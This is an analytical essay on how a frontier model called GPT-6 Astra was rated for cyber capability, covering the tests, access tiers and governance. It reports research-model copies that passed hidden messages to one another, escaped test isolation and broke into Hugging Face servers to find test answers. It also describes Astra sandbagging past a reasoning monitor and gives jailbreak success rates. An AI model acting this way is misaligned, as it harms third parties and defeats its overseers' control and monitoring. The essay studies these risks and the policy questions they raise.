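OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a flaw earns full marks if any of five attempts succeeds, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the model succeeded every time. A model with a 56% chance of success on each attempt would have an even chance of scoring 100% on all 41 flaws.

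OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the training data had included material about the flaws in the test. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra built complete exploits for them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

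The strongest evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. The model could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. When they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, it succeeded in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The flaw it used is serious, but an attacker would already need access to the machine to exploit it.

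These results show that Astra can do the kind of work the Critical threshold describes. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels", because the most convincing demonstrations involved one browser and one operating system. The framework allows for this by basing ratings on judgement as well as scores. OpenAI's choice was sensible even if the wording didn't strictly require it, because rating a borderline model too low could leave a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, while rating it too high costs money and inconveniences users.

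### Two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, used 226 challenges on real software and devices. It did not plant any flaws. Irregular had grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

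Astra solved 86 of the challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular also estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming the same price per token. But Astra was only about as good as Sol at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with Sol's 51%. An attacker who has to stay hidden would have gained less from Astra than the other scores suggest.

The difficulty labels are unreliable. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The elite group also had only seven challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so Astra's failure to solve any of them doesn't establish that it can't solve challenges at that level.

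Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reported complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. One difference between the tests is that Irregular turned off the browser's sandbox, while OpenAI left it on and Astra escaped it. Irregular says a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

The two accounts don't contradict each other if OpenAI means a product with its normal protections and Irregular means one with stronger protections than most users have. Neither gives a definition precise enough to confirm this. Test conditions might also explain the difference, since OpenAI let many copies of Astra work for more than a day with web access, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet.

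The rating depends on what "hardened" means in the threshold. There is a good case for rating Astra Critical if "hardened" describes the protection most people have on their computers when they install updates, but Irregular's results do not support that rating if it means what Irregular calls "fully hardened". AISI's later test supports the rating under the first meaning, since Astra took over a reasonably well-protected simulated network in every completed run, although nobody was defending the network.

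The first meaning matters more to ordinary organisations, because few have stronger defences. A military network or a power company's control room may still be harder to attack than either test suggests.

### When the model itself is the attacker

OpenAI plans for two routes to serious cyber harm. A person could misuse the model, or the model could take an unauthorised action although nobody asked it to attack anyone. OpenAI's 2025 framework included the second route before an incident in July 2026 showed that it could happen.

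OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during internal tests of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure those skills, and had meant to keep the models off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the incident. Separate copies of this model found a way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet through flaws in shared software. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

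Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. Most copies wrongly concluded that they needed more than the answer they already had. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted that answer, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

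The main intrusion took place on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was.

A measure of uplift would miss the harm from the Hugging Face intrusion because no human attacker gained anything. Marginal risk still covers it because the intrusion would not have happened without the models. The intrusion resulted from testing for a different danger. Turning safeguards off for a test also removes protection if the model attacks something outside the test.

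OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. For Astra, it added monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also recreated the situation in a simulation where a model could attack nearby security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Astra is better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. In one OpenAI test, researchers told the models to answer questions badly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. The researchers had ordered the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted. But because thresholds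 depend on test scores, a model could stay below one by failing deliberately.

### Giving defenders more access than strangers

Developers can keep dangerous abilities from most people and still let some defenders use them. The public version of OpenAI's Astra model reviews code for security problems and fixes them but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI gives vetted organisations and individuals wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

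In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even for vetted users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests.

Refusals are not perfect either. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 36% chance of at least one success in five attempts. OpenAI also runs programs that block dangerous answers and restricts suspicious accounts, and one answer is seldom enough for a whole attack. But an attacker could still split the work into harmless-looking requests across several accounts or steal a vetted user's account, and OpenAI lists both dangers in its own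 analysis.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is generally available with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anyone interpreting Fable's test results has to know which safeguards were on, because Fable and Mythos have the same underlying ability.

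Restricting access works only while the developer controls the model. An open-weight model can be downloaded, so it needs a safeguard built into the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

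The score rose by 48 points with the removal and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The method probably can't do much more without making the model worse at programming, because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on understanding code. Someone who downloads the model can also train it further on the missing material. The removal may deter people who lack the skill or patience to do that, but it doesn't hinder a group that has its own data.

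### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the wording and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It also earns more if it releases the model. This is a poor arrangement even if everyone is honest, because the company will tend to interpret ambiguous wording in its own favor.

Nolan quotes several safety specialists who thought that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had already met the Critical definition in July. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that a plain reading of the definition supported this view, but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating. In September it said that Astra, which had not been involved in the incident, was the first model it had designated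 Critical.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for deciding that the research model fell short. Hugging Face's servers might not count as hardened, and a few flaws in one company's systems are not exploits in "many" systems. But OpenAI had rated Astra on the basis of two main targets, so explaining its decision on the research model would have made both decisions easier to trust. The Astra rating went against OpenAI's commercial interest, at least in the short term, which suggests that the company doesn't simply choose whichever reading best suits its business.

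The wording has another weakness that independent testing wouldn't fix. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version's High threshold requires a model to automate attacks, when models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they can do that. In Yu and colleagues' trial, for example, access to an agent more than doubled people's average score. A gain like this could have given a model a medium rating under the 2023 framework, but the 2025 version has no level for it unless the gain also removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks.

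### What the safeguards cost defenders

Hugging Face also found that safeguards can hinder defenders. Its staff needed a model to read large amounts of real attack code to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

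The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. They also kept the stolen passwords in the attack records inside the company. The attacking models were running with most of their restrictions reduced. The programmer Simon Willison argues on his blog that the incident helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming software security.

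Vetting defenders in advance would solve part of this problem. Hugging Face could have applied for wider access before the attack, and in theory a hospital or a small software firm could apply too. But most organisations don't expect to need it, and an application that takes a week is useless to one that already has an intruder in its network. OpenAI also admits that Astra's checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

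Safeguards that hinder defenders are easier to justify when they restrict writing exploits than when they restrict reading the records of an attack. A criminal can use an exploit immediately, while an explanation of what an intruder has already done mostly helps the victim. Safeguards that treated the two tasks differently would hinder defenders much less, though an attacker could still pretend to be investigating someone else's attack.

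### When other models catch up

Safeguards on closed models are most useful while no downloadable model can do the same work. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that closed models were four to seven months ahead of downloadable ones. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those shown in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short time in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Daybreak Blue fits that idea if maintainers of important software use it to fix flaws before attackers can find them. The delay helps much less if the safeguards also keep most maintainers from using the model.

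If another developer released a comparable open-weight model without similar safeguards, the 2025 framework would also let OpenAI relax the protections on its own Critical models, provided that it met the conditions. This might add little risk, because anyone could already download the basic ability. But a closed model may still be cheaper, more reliable or better at the hardest steps. OpenAI would have to show that its model no longer gave attackers anything extra, which would mean comparing what they can do with and without it, a test that its threshold doesn't require.
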